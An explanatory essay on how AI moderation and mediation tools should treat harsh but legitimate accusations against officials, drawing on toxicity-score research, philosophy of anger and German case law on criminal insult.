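# How an AI discussion mediator should treat harsh but legitimate moral criticism

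## What an AI mediator does, and why angry accusations are hard for it

An AI mediator is a model that moderates a discussion, suggests or makes changes to what people write, or drafts statements for a group. The best-known early tool is Perspective, a free service that Google's unit Jigsaw launched in 2017 to rate comments for "toxicity". At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The New York Times was among the publishers that used it. Language models can now also rate comments, rewrite them, or write a text for many people to sign.

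Accusations of serious wrongdoing are hard for all such systems to handle because they look a lot like abuse. In a public consultation on contaminated water, for example, a resident might write to the officials in charge, "You knew the water was poisoning our kids and you signed it off anyway. You are liars and cowards."

The opening sentence is a grave factual allegation that the water harmed children, the officials knew, and they approved it anyway. Lab results, emails and a signature on a form could support or refute each part. The rest is mostly insult. Calling the officials "cowards" judges their character. Calling them "liars" is also an insult, but it includes an allegation that they told the public something they knew was false.

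### Judging, rewording and drafting

A mediator that judges comments decides, or helps a person decide, whether they appear. The documentation for Coral, commenting software for news publishers, describes a typical sequence. If a comment's toxicity score exceeds the site's threshold, the author gets a warning and a chance to revise. If the revised version still exceeds it, the software withholds the comment and sends it to a human moderator, who sees the score. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes other uses of scores: some sites sort the moderators' queue by score, and some publish everything below a threshold without anyone reading it. Jigsaw itself advised against fully automated moderation because the models will always make some mistakes. The resident can first get a notice that the complaint may be toxic, and the complaint can then be delayed or deleted.

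People also disagree with each other about which comments to publish. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how 863 registered users, the platform's AI system and professional moderators judged the same real comments from a US publisher, in categories ranging from personal attacks to doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The users chose to publish roughly two-thirds of the comments. Their choices were closer to the AI system's sorting than to the professionals' rulings, and the gap was widest for particular items and categories, especially hate speech. Barnoy concludes that users, AI systems and professionals apply different thresholds and cannot stand in for one another. A builder who wants a mediator to "decide as people would" therefore has to choose which people's judgments it should follow.

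The mildest form of rewording is a warning like Coral's, which leaves the rewriting to the comment's author. Jigsaw also published code for tools that give people feedback as they type. A language model can go further and write the new sentence itself, which risks losing the accusation. "I am worried about how the water approval was handled" is a polite version of the resident's comment, but it drops the claims that someone knew of the harm and signed the approval. "You approved this water knowing that it was harming our children, and you lied to us about it" removes one insult and keeps the whole charge. Speakers who follow politeness norms turn to safe topics, hedged opinions and token agreement, according to work by Holtgraves that Papacharissi (2004) reviews in *Democracy online*. A model rewording comments to sound polite may well do the same.

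A mediator that drafts group statements reads what many participants wrote and composes a text they can jointly endorse. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a prominent example. Seeking joint endorsement favours wording that nobody objects to. If the officials are also in the group, the only sentence everybody accepts might be "Participants expressed concern about water quality and communication." That sentence leaves out the accusation, even though no comment was deleted.

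### Rude speech and intolerant speech

Incivility is a rude, disrespectful or heated way of saying something. Intolerance is speech that denies people equal standing or rights because of who they are, and it can be polite.

The distinction goes back to Papacharissi's study of 287 discussion threads in political newsgroups. Scholars at the time often used "civility" and "politeness" interchangeably, but Papacharissi defined politeness as etiquette and civility as respect for the collective traditions of democracy. By that standard, most of the messages were civil. The Engaging News Project, which studied online civic discussion, quotes the corresponding definition of incivility: "behaviors that threaten democracy, deny people their personal freedoms, and stereotype social groups".

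Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* keeps Papacharissi's distinction but changes the terms. Rossini uses "incivility" only for tone, and roughly what Papacharissi called uncivil becomes "intolerance", so readers of the older literature need to watch for the change. In Rossini's test, a comment is merely uncivil if removing the vulgar word or name-calling leaves a civil comment with the same substance. An intolerant comment is still intolerant after that edit, and it may contain no harsh word to remove, as in Rossini's example that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote.

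| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | "Please publish the test results." | "People on welfare should not be allowed to vote." |
| **Uncivil** | "This plan is garbage and so is whoever wrote it." | "Those parasites on welfare shouldn't get a vote." |

The water comment is uncivil but not intolerant. It attacks the officials for something they allegedly did and could have avoided doing, whereas someone attacked for their ethnicity could not have avoided the attack by acting differently. But Rossini's test does not fully separate the comment's tone from its substance. Removing "cowards" would only soften the tone, while removing "liars" would also remove an allegation. Rossini's coding scheme counts lying and aspersions as a subtype of incivility, so it treats a charge of official deceit partly as a matter of tone, even though deceit is the substance of the complaint.

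Incivility and intolerance often occur separately, which matters a good deal to a mediator. Rossini's coders read 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, posted on Facebook and news sites, and found 37.8% uncivil and 7.8% intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil. A filter that removed every uncivil comment would have deleted more than a third of the discussion, mostly comments that weren't intolerant, and left almost half of the intolerant comments in place.

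*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) labelled 2,030 memes from a dataset for testing hate-speech detectors. It found that 31% were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant. About seven in ten uncivil memes were intolerant, compared with one in ten of Rossini's uncivil comments. For a model trained on hate-speech benchmarks, rudeness is therefore good statistical evidence of intolerance. If a public consultation resembles Rossini's news comments, inferring intolerance from rudeness will usually be wrong.

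### Whether a comment may stand, and whether it is true

Moral outrage is anger at conduct that the speaker sees as morally wrong, usually with blame and a demand for a response. The resident's comment is a clear example, even if its demand is implicit. Legitimate moral criticism is an accusation about conduct, based on grounds that others could check, whether or not anyone later proves it true. Warranted outrage is moral outrage at a serious wrong that actually happened.

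When the facts are in doubt, criticism can be legitimate even if the outrage it expresses turns out to be unwarranted. Suppose an inquiry finds that the lab had mixed up its samples and that the officials had good reason to think the water was safe. The resident's outrage was then unwarranted, but the comment was still legitimate criticism. It named an act and the people responsible, and the inquiry could check it and show that it was mistaken.

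People often confuse whether the comment may stay up with whether its accusation is true. A moderator who removes it because "nothing has been proven" makes proof a condition of speaking, and in a complaint against officials, much of the proof is likely to be in the officials' own files. The opposite mistake is to treat leaving a comment up as agreeing with it.

A mediator can often decide whether the comment may stand by reading it and the thread around it. It can check whether the comment concerns something the officials did in their role, whether evidence could settle the accusation, and whether the comment contains a threat or an attack on who they are. To judge whether the accusation is true, the mediator would need test results and approval records that it probably does not have. Barnoy's study uses a similar division between civil norms and epistemic ones (those about knowledge and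 evidence), and covers only the civil norms.

The separation has limits, since a site may ban claims that the author knows to be false, and truth can decide who is liable in defamation law. But it covers many ordinary cases and also helps with drafting. "Several residents accuse the officials of approving water that they knew to be harmful" is accurate whatever the inquiry finds, as long as several residents did say so.

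### What a toxicity score measures

A toxicity score is a number that a classifier gives a comment to rate how toxic it is. For Perspective, Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and is likely to make someone leave the discussion.

Rieder and Skop reconstructed how Jigsaw turned this into a number. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label per comment and trained neural networks to predict the label from the words. Given a new comment, the model returns a value between 0 and 1, meant as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. This value doesn't measure severity, so a remark that nearly everyone finds a bit rude can score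 higher than a veiled threat that half its readers miss.

Even as a likelihood the number needs care. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and real discussions are nothing like that. The size of the effect is easy to work out. If a score *s* were exactly right for the half-and-half dataset, then in a discussion where a share *π* of comments is toxic, the probability that a comment with that score is toxic would be

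$$P = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, analysed 1.25 million news comments. Crowd raters had called 7.6% of them toxic (*π* = 0.076). At that rate, a comment that scores 0.8 has about a 25% chance of being toxic, so a moderator who reads the score as an 80% chance would overestimate the probability about threefold.

There is also a gap between the definition and the labels. In the published definition a comment has to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make someone leave. The instructions to the raters, Hartmann and colleagues note, let either part suffice. This is bad news for accusations in particular. An official who reads "you approved this water knowing it was harmful" may well want to leave the discussion, however calm the phrasing, and under the looser rule a rater could call the comment toxic for that reason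 alone. (Whether toxic comments do drive people away is itself in dispute. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds *reduced* the time people spent there.)

Perspective also scores each text in isolation, so the resident's words get the same score whether they are addressed to the officials who signed the approval or to an uninvolved neighbour. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scores only the first 501 characters. If a resident opens with anger and puts the test results in the third paragraph, the score reflects the anger but not the results.

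Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It will not directly help clients move to other tools, and it attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Language models are taking over Perspective's work. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend that sites switch to general language-model tools, and Yue and Vance expect researchers to switch to them for measurement too.

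The change could help the resident. Some newer moderation models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy along with the comment, and a site can state in that policy that accusing officials over their official conduct is not a violation. Perspective did not accept such instructions. As Hartmann and colleagues observe, whoever writes the policy then chooses the definition. But Yue and Vance found that language models over-flag comments containing "you", a word the resident uses three times.

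### Silencing the resident, licensing abuse

A mediator can wrongly silence the resident who wrote the water comment. It can flag an acceptable comment as a violation, which is a false positive, or do similar damage by losing the accusation in a rewording or a group statement. Either error harms the resident and other parents who might have recognised their own case. If the accusation is true, the error also harms the children who go on drinking the water and benefits the officials who did wrong.

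The mediator can also permit abuse of the officials if it lets all anger through because the cause is so grave. The next comments might give a technician's home address and say that someone of her background should never have had the job. This harms her, though she may have signed nothing, and it harms any participant who decides that the consultation is no place for them.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, at least when a mediator judges comments by a single threshold on a score. Moderators who disagree about a comment may therefore be disagreeing about which error is worse, a possibility Barnoy raises, citing earlier work on moderation dilemmas. Letting abuse through is also easier to notice, because the officials who receive it can read it and complain. When a mediator holds back a resident's comment, the other residents don't learn that it existed, and when it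 drops the accusation from a group statement, even the resident may miss the change.

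## Deciding whether anger deserves protection in a discussion

A mediator could restate the resident's accusation without the anger: "The officials approved the water knowing that it harmed children, and then misled the public." Whether this version loses anything worth keeping depends on the purpose of anger. Some philosophers think anger is a liability even when the complaint is just, while others think it does something a calm sentence can't.

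### The case for civility

John Rawls, the philosopher most often linked to a duty of civility, said little about tone. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he describes civility as a moral duty that the law should not enforce. Citizens who take a position on fundamental political questions should be able to explain it by values that others could reasonably accept, and should be willing to listen. A furious comment about poisoned children easily meets the first requirement, since nobody needs a particular religion to see what is wrong with poisoning children, while a courteous comment that rests entirely on one church's doctrine may not. Calling people "liars and cowards" hardly shows a willingness to listen, but Rawls gives a designer no general rule against harsh words.

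Martha Nussbaum follows Aristotle in holding that anger always includes a wish for payback, however vague. As Silva explains in *The Efficacy of Anger*, Nussbaum argues from this that the angry person either believes the offender's suffering will undo the harm, which is "magical thinking", or wants to lower the offender's standing, which shows a narcissistic concern with rank. Nussbaum grants that discrimination lowers its victims' standing, but denies that humiliating the discriminator repairs it.

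Nussbaum allows one exception, "Transition-Anger", which drops the wish for payback and looks to what should happen next. Her model is Martin Luther King's speeches. A resident who felt this kind of anger might write, "This is outrageous. Shut off the supply today and tell us who is going to fix it." Nussbaum thinks such anger is rare and takes unusual self-discipline, so it would be a demanding standard for a mediator to apply to everyone.

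Glen Pettigrove objects that anger impairs judgement. *Reframing Affective Injustice* (Hildebrand and Jackson, 2025) summarises the experimental psychology he collected with Koji Tanaka, which found that angry people attribute too much responsibility to others, rely more on stereotypes of outsiders, and are slower to change their minds when the evidence warrants it. The "you knew" in the water comment is the kind of claim that anger makes people too ready to believe. Pettigrove also expects anger to make its targets defensive, so that they stop listening to the complaint.

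Protecting anger also affects people who might leave the discussion. In the Pew Research Center's *Online Harassment 2017*, a survey of 4,248 American adults, 27% said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed, and 13% had stopped using a service for that reason. Pew's definition of harassment runs from name-calling to stalking and physical threats, so a designer can't use these figures to work out how many people leave because of an angry but legitimate accusation. These people's interests still matter, and the angry resident can lose out too if a neighbour who has the missing test results keeps quiet because the thread looks vicious.

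### Srinivasan's argument

Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, starts from a debate at the Cambridge Union in 1965. James Baldwin described what slavery and its aftermath had done to Black Americans. William F. Buckley, a conservative editor, conceded that the situation was "dastardly" but warned that Black anger would only hurt Black people. Srinivasan calls this the counterproductivity critique, and for the sake of argument accepts its factual premise. Suppose that the anger really would make things worse. The argument then goes:

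1. Whether anger is useful and whether it is justified are separate questions. If an unfaithful lover says "don't be angry, it'll just make me cheat more", the remark may be true, but it ignores the betrayal and adds a second wrong to it.
2. Anger is *apt* when it fits what happened. There must be a genuine moral violation, the angry person must know of it, the violation must be what moves them, and the anger must be in proportion. Consequences don't come into it.
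3. Apt anger has value in itself. Srinivasan compares it to appreciating beauty, which is worth something beyond knowing that a thing is beautiful. A person who recognised every injustice, and always acted correctly, but felt nothing would be missing something. Anger also marks a wrong in public and calls on others to share in condemning it.
4. When apt anger would backfire, its victim therefore has to give up one real good to get another. Anyone who says that the victim must not get angry owes an account of why prudence should win. "It will backfire" states the problem and doesn't resolve it.
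5. Forcing victims of injustice into this choice wrongs them again. Srinivasan calls the further wrong *affective injustice*.

Suppose the officials did know about the water and ignore angry complaints. The resident can write calmly and perhaps get clean water, or write as angrily as the situation deserves and get nothing. Srinivasan would count having to make that choice as a second injustice, beyond the contaminated water. If the lab had mixed up its samples, the anger would be excusable but not apt.

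Srinivasan's conclusion is more modest than its reputation suggests. She accepts that giving up one's anger is sometimes worth it, and insists only that doing so is a sacrifice. Her argument is also about what victims may feel and do, so it doesn't directly settle what a forum has to publish.

### Feeling angry and writing angrily

Srinivasan argues that telling the resident to feel as angry as they like but write differently works only if anger is a private feeling that people can detach from behaviour. Psychologists usually treat raised voices and hard stares as part of anger. Upbringing can change how people express it, so someone from a family that never shouts can be angry quietly. But a person without that training can't be angry without showing it, at least not yet. Srinivasan extends the point to political rhetoric, arguing that for a speaker like Baldwin, finding the stinging phrase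 was part of getting angry.

The extension is the weakest part of the argument for typed comments. A face reddens involuntarily, but someone who types "cowards" can reconsider the word for as long as they like before posting it. Hildebrand and Jackson also think that feeling and action can be separated more easily than Srinivasan allows. They cite Owen Flanagan on how much the expression of anger varies: Americans associate it with yelling and hitting, Belgians with ignoring people and withdrawing.

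That variation is also a reason not to use a tone filter. If angry people in one culture shout and in another go silent, the shouting comment isn't necessarily the angriest, and a tool that rewrites everything in one "neutral" register is using some particular group's register. The 2025 paper *Don't go reading my emotions* warns of this in AI tools that deal with people's emotions. It uses the term "emotional imperialism" for a dominant group imposing its emotional norms on a marginalised group and marking that group's own norms as deviant.

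### What the critics dispute

Nussbaum's dilemma fails if anger can exist without a wish for payback, and Srinivasan thinks it commonly does. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the pain this caused, which is different from wanting the friend to be injured. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, answers that disappointment and disapproval can also carry a wish for recognition. For Paytas, anger differs from these in its hostility, which is arguably bad in itself, and people can recognise a wrong and fight it without being hostile.

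In a thought experiment, Paytas says that a furious person would get little satisfaction from delivering a note that set out the offence thoughtfully and objectively, because the note probably wouldn't hurt. A language model produces more or less this kind of note when it "improves" an angry comment. Paytas and Srinivasan can both predict that the resident will dislike the polite version, but they disagree about whether that dislike deserves respect. Another possible explanation for the dislike is that a measured note can make a grave wrong look like an administrative one.

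Hildebrand and Jackson object to the category of aptness itself. They take two standards for it from the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson: an emotion must have the right *shape* (the situation really has the features that the emotion responds to) and the right *size*. They see a problem with size, because anger spills over from one part of life to another. For example, a soldier comes home to an unfaithful spouse and is angry, with good reason, about both the war and the affair. They see no way to say how much of the resulting fury is too much, and propose to judge conduct by ordinary moral limits. They hold that merely feeling angry needs no defence, and that acting from anger is acceptable as long as it respects other people but unacceptable when nothing constrains it.

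Srinivasan's answer on how much anger is apt is that the standard is undemanding. Just as people can know many things without reasoning perfectly, they can be aptly angry without their anger being perfectly directed or proportionate. That may satisfy someone reflecting on their own anger, but it doesn't help a mediator much, because even a loose standard requires knowing whether the officials did what they are accused of.

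A blog post, *Amia Srinivasan's contribution to conservative thought* (2022), disputes the claim that people who advise restraint have something special to explain. We tell a grieving mother not to break down too often in front of her children, and a job candidate whose bus was late to calm down before the interview. Both have every reason for their feelings, and nobody treats the advice as suspect. If Buckley's advice was suspect, the blogger argues, that was because he stood on the other side of the debate. The examples are well chosen, but neither involves wrongdoing, and Srinivasan's complaint is partly that such advice treats other people's misconduct as if nobody were responsible for it. The point about the adviser does apply to mediators. People have more reason to suspect the advice that "a calmer version may get a better hearing" when it comes from software that the water authority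 pays for than when it comes from a residents' association.

Other philosophers accept that the conflict is real but doubt that it is an *injustice*. Stockdale (2024), in *(Why) Do We Need a Theory of Affective Injustice?*, observes that people often choose between fitting and prudent emotions. For example, envy of a friend's sporting talent might be fitting and still ruin the friendship. According to Stockdale, Plunkett (2021), in *Anger, Fitting Attitudes, and Srinivasan's Category of "Affective Injustice"*, has a similar worry about the word "injustice". Gallegos (2021), in *Affective injustice and fundamental affective goods*, says that Srinivasan never specifies what would make something an affective injustice, and so can't explain why these cases count.

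Srinivasan mentions a narrower version in a footnote, and it holds up better against Stockdale's examples. On this version, affective injustice arises only when anger backfires *because* others treat the angry person unfairly, for instance by hearing a woman's complaint as hysteria. People are responsible for this treatment in a way that nobody is responsible for the friend's talent. A mediator can also make anger backfire. If a forum ranks angry comments last, the ranking makes anger counterproductive there, so the operator can't then cite anger's poor results as a reason for residents to calm down.

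### Whom a norm of calm favours

A rule that enforces calm could be unfair even if Nussbaum and Paytas are right that everyone would do better without anger, because some people find such a rule much easier to follow than others. Iris Marion Young makes this case in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). Young distinguishes keeping people out of a discussion from internal exclusion, which is letting them in but not taking them seriously. Norms that favor articulate, dispassionate and orderly speech internally exclude people who didn't learn to talk that way at school or at work. Young asks deliberators to give weight to greeting, rhetoric and narrative alongside argument.

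Lynn Sanders makes a harsher criticism in *Against Deliberation* (1997). Drawing on studies of American juries, in which men and people of higher status talked more, Sanders argues that calls for moderate, rational discussion discredit in advance anyone whose views come across as impassioned or extreme. Sanders proposes testimony instead, in which people describe the matter from their own perspective without having to find common ground. The water comment is already close to testimony, unlike the calm sentence at the head of this section, which anybody could have written.

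Derek Edyvane argues in *Incivility as Dissent* (2020) that rudeness can itself be a way of dissenting. When the resident calls the officials cowards, the resident withholds the deference that officials normally receive in a public consultation, and a polite paraphrase restores it. Srinivasan doubts that apt anger at injustice breaches any duty of civility, and suspects that appeals to civility often defend the status quo.

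These arguments defend people with little power who are speaking to people with more, but permitting anger would also protect a well-connected developer who shouts down a tenant. Hostile threads drive out shy and inexperienced speakers as well as officials. The jury studies don't show that permitting anger would make participation more equal, because high-status speakers might dominate an angry discussion as thoroughly as a calm one. Young and Sanders do establish that "be calm" isn't a neutral rule, so a designer who adopts it should check which speakers the mediator warns.

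### Anger on every side

Srinivasan's examples mostly come from the left, but the argument doesn't require that. Anger is apt only if there was a real moral violation, so telling apt anger from inapt requires a prior view of what is wrong. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, makes this point about voters in "left behind" regions. In Bertram's view, their anger at governments that neglected their towns responds to an injustice, but anger at the mere presence of immigrants doesn't, because nobody is entitled to a country without them. Srinivasan sorts the anger of Trump voters in a similar way in a later interview, *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025). Some of it is inapt, and some responds to genuine economic insecurity that the voters wrongly blame on migrants and minorities.

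A conservative can accept the theory of apt anger and still disagree about which anger is apt. The blogger's examples are a child who is told to be happy about her parents' divorce, and a man whose partner ends a pregnancy the couple had been planning for. Buckley at least admitted that Baldwin had a grievance, but the blogger says these people are told they have none, and that in liberal societies this happens more often to people with conservative grievances. A theory of anger can't settle whether anyone wronged the child or the man, because that depends on moral questions about divorce and abortion.

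So a mediator that protected only apt anger would have to take sides on those questions, usually without telling anyone. After a pandemic, one person might tell a health minister, "You locked our parents away to die alone and called it safety," and another might say, "You let our parents die so the pubs could open." They disagree about lockdowns, but both accuse an official of a decision and its consequences, and a mediator can let both comments stand without taking a position on lockdowns.

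A mediator can use a version of Bertram's distinction that doesn't need a theory of justice. "You shut the plant and left us with nothing" is about what someone did, while "Those people don't belong on our street" is intolerance, even if the speaker's hardship is real.

Some anger fits neither description. "You people have ruined this town" names no act that anyone could check. Friedrich (2024), in *The Bellwether of Oppression*, warns against dismissing such anger. Friedrich argues that rage is fundamentally a response to having one's aims thwarted, and that working out what it is about takes interpretation and political effort. If we listen only to anger that already fits our theory of justice, Friedrich argues, we gain nothing from it. A mediator can let that work begin by keeping such comments or asking the people who wrote them what happened.

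### What outrage does online

Much of the dispute is about whether anger works, which is partly an empirical question. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to detect outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who got more likes and shares for outrage tended to express slightly more of it the next day, with a doubling of the feedback predicting an increase of about 2 to 3%. The team then ran two experiments in which a total of 240 people chose between outraged and neutral posts on a simulated platform. Their choices shifted towards whichever kind earned approval.

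Some outrage online is therefore a response to other people's approval, so the amount of outrage is a poor measure of how bad the wrong was. The study can't show that the outrage people approved of was unwarranted, since people also approve of accurate accusations. For designers, it suggests changing how outrage is rewarded more than changing what people write. A consultation site, for example, can hide like counts without editing or removing any comments.

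Readers also tend to overestimate how angry writers are. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues contacted people soon after they had tweeted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people who read the tweets systematically overestimated that outrage, and those who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated it by more. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led participants to think whole groups were angrier and more hostile than they were. The writers may have played down their anger when asked, but if the gap is even partly real, a mediator that learns from readers' impressions will overestimate writers' hostility. The finding also partly supports the case for civility, because overestimating outrage can itself make a discussion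 seem nastier than it is.

Silva reviews surveys, published by Tausch and colleagues in 2011, that bear on whether anger mobilises people and on Nussbaum's claim that it seeks payback. German students facing higher tuition fees said how likely they were to take various actions. Anger correlated most strongly with willingness to take part in petitions, leafleting and demonstrations, and correlated negatively with willingness to take destructive actions such as arson. Among Muslims in Aligarh, an Indian city with a history of riots, anger had no relation to support for violence against the Hindu majority. In research on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, however, anger promoted both constructive and destructive actions. The student survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and none of this work shows how the targets of anger or bystanders react when they read it.

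*Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media, But Not the Number of Signatures They Receive* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2024) bases the finding in its title on over a million posts on X that linked to petitions. In *The Paradox of Viral Outrage*, Sawaoka and Monin (2018) ran experiments in which a total of 3,377 participants read angry replies to an offensive post. Participants tended to approve of a single angry reply, but when many people had posted similar replies, they were more inclined to see the same reply as bullying and to sympathise with the offender.

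On this evidence, outrage spreads a grievance and can rally people who share it, while a pile-on can reduce sympathy for it. Whether outrage persuades officials remains largely untested. Consistent with this pattern, Srinivasan said in a 2025 interview that anger most often backfires when no organised movement exists to direct it. A resident commenting alone on a consultation page has no such movement to direct their anger.

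### What a designer can take from the dispute

Philosophers who want less anger are mostly advising angry people, and a moderator who quotes them to justify deleting comments has misread them. Paytas recommends *prevention*, or gradually becoming less prone to anger, but warns that refusing to acknowledge or express anger can cause trouble later. Hildebrand and Jackson think we would probably do best to train ourselves out of anger, but still hold that others should hear a claim of injustice however the victim expresses it. A designer therefore doesn't need to decide who is right about anger before adopting a firm rule that an angry tone alone is no reason to remove or discount an accusation.

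Both sides also accept limits on what angry people may do. Srinivasan treats violence separately from other expressions of anger because it is wrong in itself, even when it doesn't backfire. Hildebrand and Jackson require respect for persons throughout. Neither position excuses a comment that threatens a technician or attacks her ethnicity, even when the anger behind it is apt. The two positions also give a mediator no reason to score how apt a comment's anger is. Scoring would require facts about the case and a theory of justice, and a public body shouldn't establish a theory of justice through software.

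Other decisions do depend on taking a side, and a site should take it openly:

- *Whether a calm paraphrase is a full substitute.* For Paytas it can keep everything of value. For Srinivasan and Sanders it loses part of what the resident was communicating, so the original should stay available even if a summary sits above it.
- *What to do with insults that carry no allegation, such as "cowards".* Edyvane's argument gives a reason to keep them, and the interests of people who leave hostile threads give a reason to ask for their removal. Courts in the United States protect a great deal of rude speech against the government, but that doesn't settle what makes a good consultation.
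- *Whether to advise calm.* The blogger would let a mediator say that a softer version may persuade more people. Srinivasan would want it to admit what the advice costs, and why the officials' reaction to anger is the resident's problem. Given how little is known about persuading officials, a mediator shouldn't promise that politeness will work.
- *How far to promote an angry comment once it has been allowed.* A right to post is not a right to the top of the page. Ranking by likes pays people for outrage, and ranking by calmness penalises it. Sorting by date or by topic avoids both, at the price of burying some comments that most readers would have wanted to see.

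## Drawing the line: tests from courts and the Oversight Board

If an angry tone alone is no reason to remove an accusation, a mediator needs another way to tell the water comment from abuse. Courts have worked on this problem for decades, because officials prosecute and sue people who insult them. The most detailed test comes from Germany, where insult is a crime and the Federal Constitutional Court regularly reviews whether convictions for it respect fundamental rights.

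### Germany's test for criminal insult

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Clarification of constitutional standards applying to criminal convictions for derogatory statements* (2020) summarises the steps a criminal court must follow. The criminal court first works out what the statement meant, then checks whether it falls under one of three narrow exceptions, which allow a conviction without further weighing. If none applies, as is usual, the court must balance the harm to the target's honour against the harm a conviction would do to free expression.

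HRRS's *Schutz der Meinungsfreiheit und Strafbarkeit wegen Beleidigung* (2026), a law journal's full text of a December 2025 court order, contains the rules for interpreting a statement. Judges ask how a reasonable, unprejudiced average audience would understand the words. Neither the speaker's private intention nor the target's interpretation decides the meaning. Judges must consider the surrounding text and any circumstances the audience could see. If a statement has several plausible meanings, a court can't convict on the worst one without first giving sound reasons for rejecting the others, though it can ignore far-fetched ones. It also can't separate the facts in a statement from the opinions if doing so distorts the meaning.

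These rules would help the resident. "You are liars and cowards" is plain abuse on its own, but when it follows "You knew the water was poisoning our kids and you signed it off anyway", it is a conclusion about what the officials did. A classifier that rates a comment without its thread leaves out much of this context.

The exceptions are these:

- *Calumny* (*Schmähkritik*) has no discernible link to an objective discussion, and its only purpose is to denigrate someone. The court's examples are a private feud that has taken on a life of its own and baseless vilification online out of hatred.
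- *Formal invective* is the deliberate use of extreme swear words that society condemns in any context, such as faecal terms. A word that slips out in the heat of an argument doesn't count.
- *An assault on human dignity* denies a specific person the core of their personality, which goes well beyond damaging their reputation.

Germany's Constitutional Court holds that calumny differs in kind from a very bad insult, though criminal courts keep confusing the two. A deeply derogatory statement may lack all objectivity and still be an excessive way of criticising something or expressing indignation about real events. It then has a purpose besides denigration, so a court can't skip the balancing. The resident's comment, for example, would still be about the water approval if it contained ten more insults. If severity were enough to make a statement calumny, people with the gravest complaints would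 lose protection most easily, since grave wrongs provoke the strongest words.

A toxicity threshold therefore can't detect calumny, however high a site sets it, because a furious comment about the approval is linked to a real dispute, while a fairly mild sneer at an official's face may not be. A list of banned words could roughly imitate only one of the exceptions, formal invective, because it depends on the words themselves.

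The exceptions still lead to convictions. HRRS's *Erfolglose Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen eine Verurteilung wegen Beleidigung durch Schmähung von Politikerinnen* (2025) reports a failed constitutional complaint against a conviction for vilifying women politicians on a YouTube channel. But a criminal court that relies on an exception has to explain why it applies, and the Constitutional Court will overturn a conviction that rests on a mistake about this.

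### What goes into the balance

The outcome of most cases depends on the balancing. The court lists considerations that may matter, and judges need to discuss only those relevant to the case.

| Consideration | Favours the speaker | Favours the target |
|---|---|---|
| What the words attack | Social reputation | The basic respect owed to everyone |
| Contribution to debate | Helps the public form an opinion | Mainly stirs up feeling against individuals |
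| Side of the target's life | Conduct in office | Private life |
| Target's position | A politician who sought attention | A minor official whose job involves the public |
| Circumstances | Said in a heated moment | Planned, or said by someone with the training to know the limits |
| Occasion | A concrete and understandable reason, especially a legal dispute | A trivial reason or a pretext |
| Reach | Spoken, or seen by few people | Written, repeated, illustrated with photos of the target, or prominent online |

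Two principles affect the weight of these considerations. Free speech developed largely to protect criticism of the powerful, so citizens may attack officials in accusing and personal terms for how they use their power. But the public also has an interest in protecting officials, because people won't take on public roles if anyone may degrade them without limit.

The court values speech for more than its use to public debate. In the 2025 order, the court says free expression includes the freedom to bring one's personal sense of injustice into the world, with all the emotion that goes with it. This is close to Srinivasan's view that anger can be worth something even when it achieves nothing, although the court protects the emotion without asking whether it is apt.

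The water comment would probably do well under these tests. It concerns an official decision and children's health, and the resident has an obvious reason to be angry. Against that, the resident typed it, had time to reconsider, and posted it publicly. If the people who signed the form were junior technicians, the case for protecting them would be stronger. It would be stronger still if the resident posted their photographs every day for a month.

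The court also withholds protection from factual claims that the speaker knows are false or that someone has proved false. The resident's claim that the officials knew is protected while the facts are unsettled. Once an inquiry has shown that the lab mixed up its samples, repeating the claim as fact is no longer protected.

### Four insults from 2020

The court applied the test to four convictions at once in May 2020. It upheld two and overturned two.

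A father had spent years in court over access to his daughter and had not been allowed any contact with her since 2012. When an appeal court ruled against him in 2016, he published three blog posts that named the judges, showed their photographs and called them "antisocial judicial criminals". The posts weren't calumny, because they concerned a real ruling. He still lost when the courts weighed the competing interests, because he had attacked the judges repeatedly, on a public blog, with names and pictures, and the personal attack largely overshadowed his complaint. The Federal Constitutional Court thought hardly any other result was possible.

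The other conviction it upheld began with a dispute with a public library over ordering a book. A man wrote in an application to an administrative court that the head of the city's legal department was disposed by her personality to commit serious crimes, and that her "mental anomalies" were the subject of court proceedings. He had filed the motion for her psychiatric assessment himself, and no court had yet decided on it. Few people saw the application, and it concerned her official duties, both of which counted in his favour. But the insult was severe and only weakly connected to the facts, some of which he had deliberately misrepresented.

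One of the overturned convictions concerned a lawyer for an animal welfare organisation, who complained that a department head at a veterinary agency had delayed a permit and was withholding expenses. The lawyer called the official's conduct malicious, abusive of his office and "generally antisocial". The criminal court considered these words in the abstract and saw only a wish to discredit the official, but the Constitutional Court found that they were obviously linked to an ongoing dispute.

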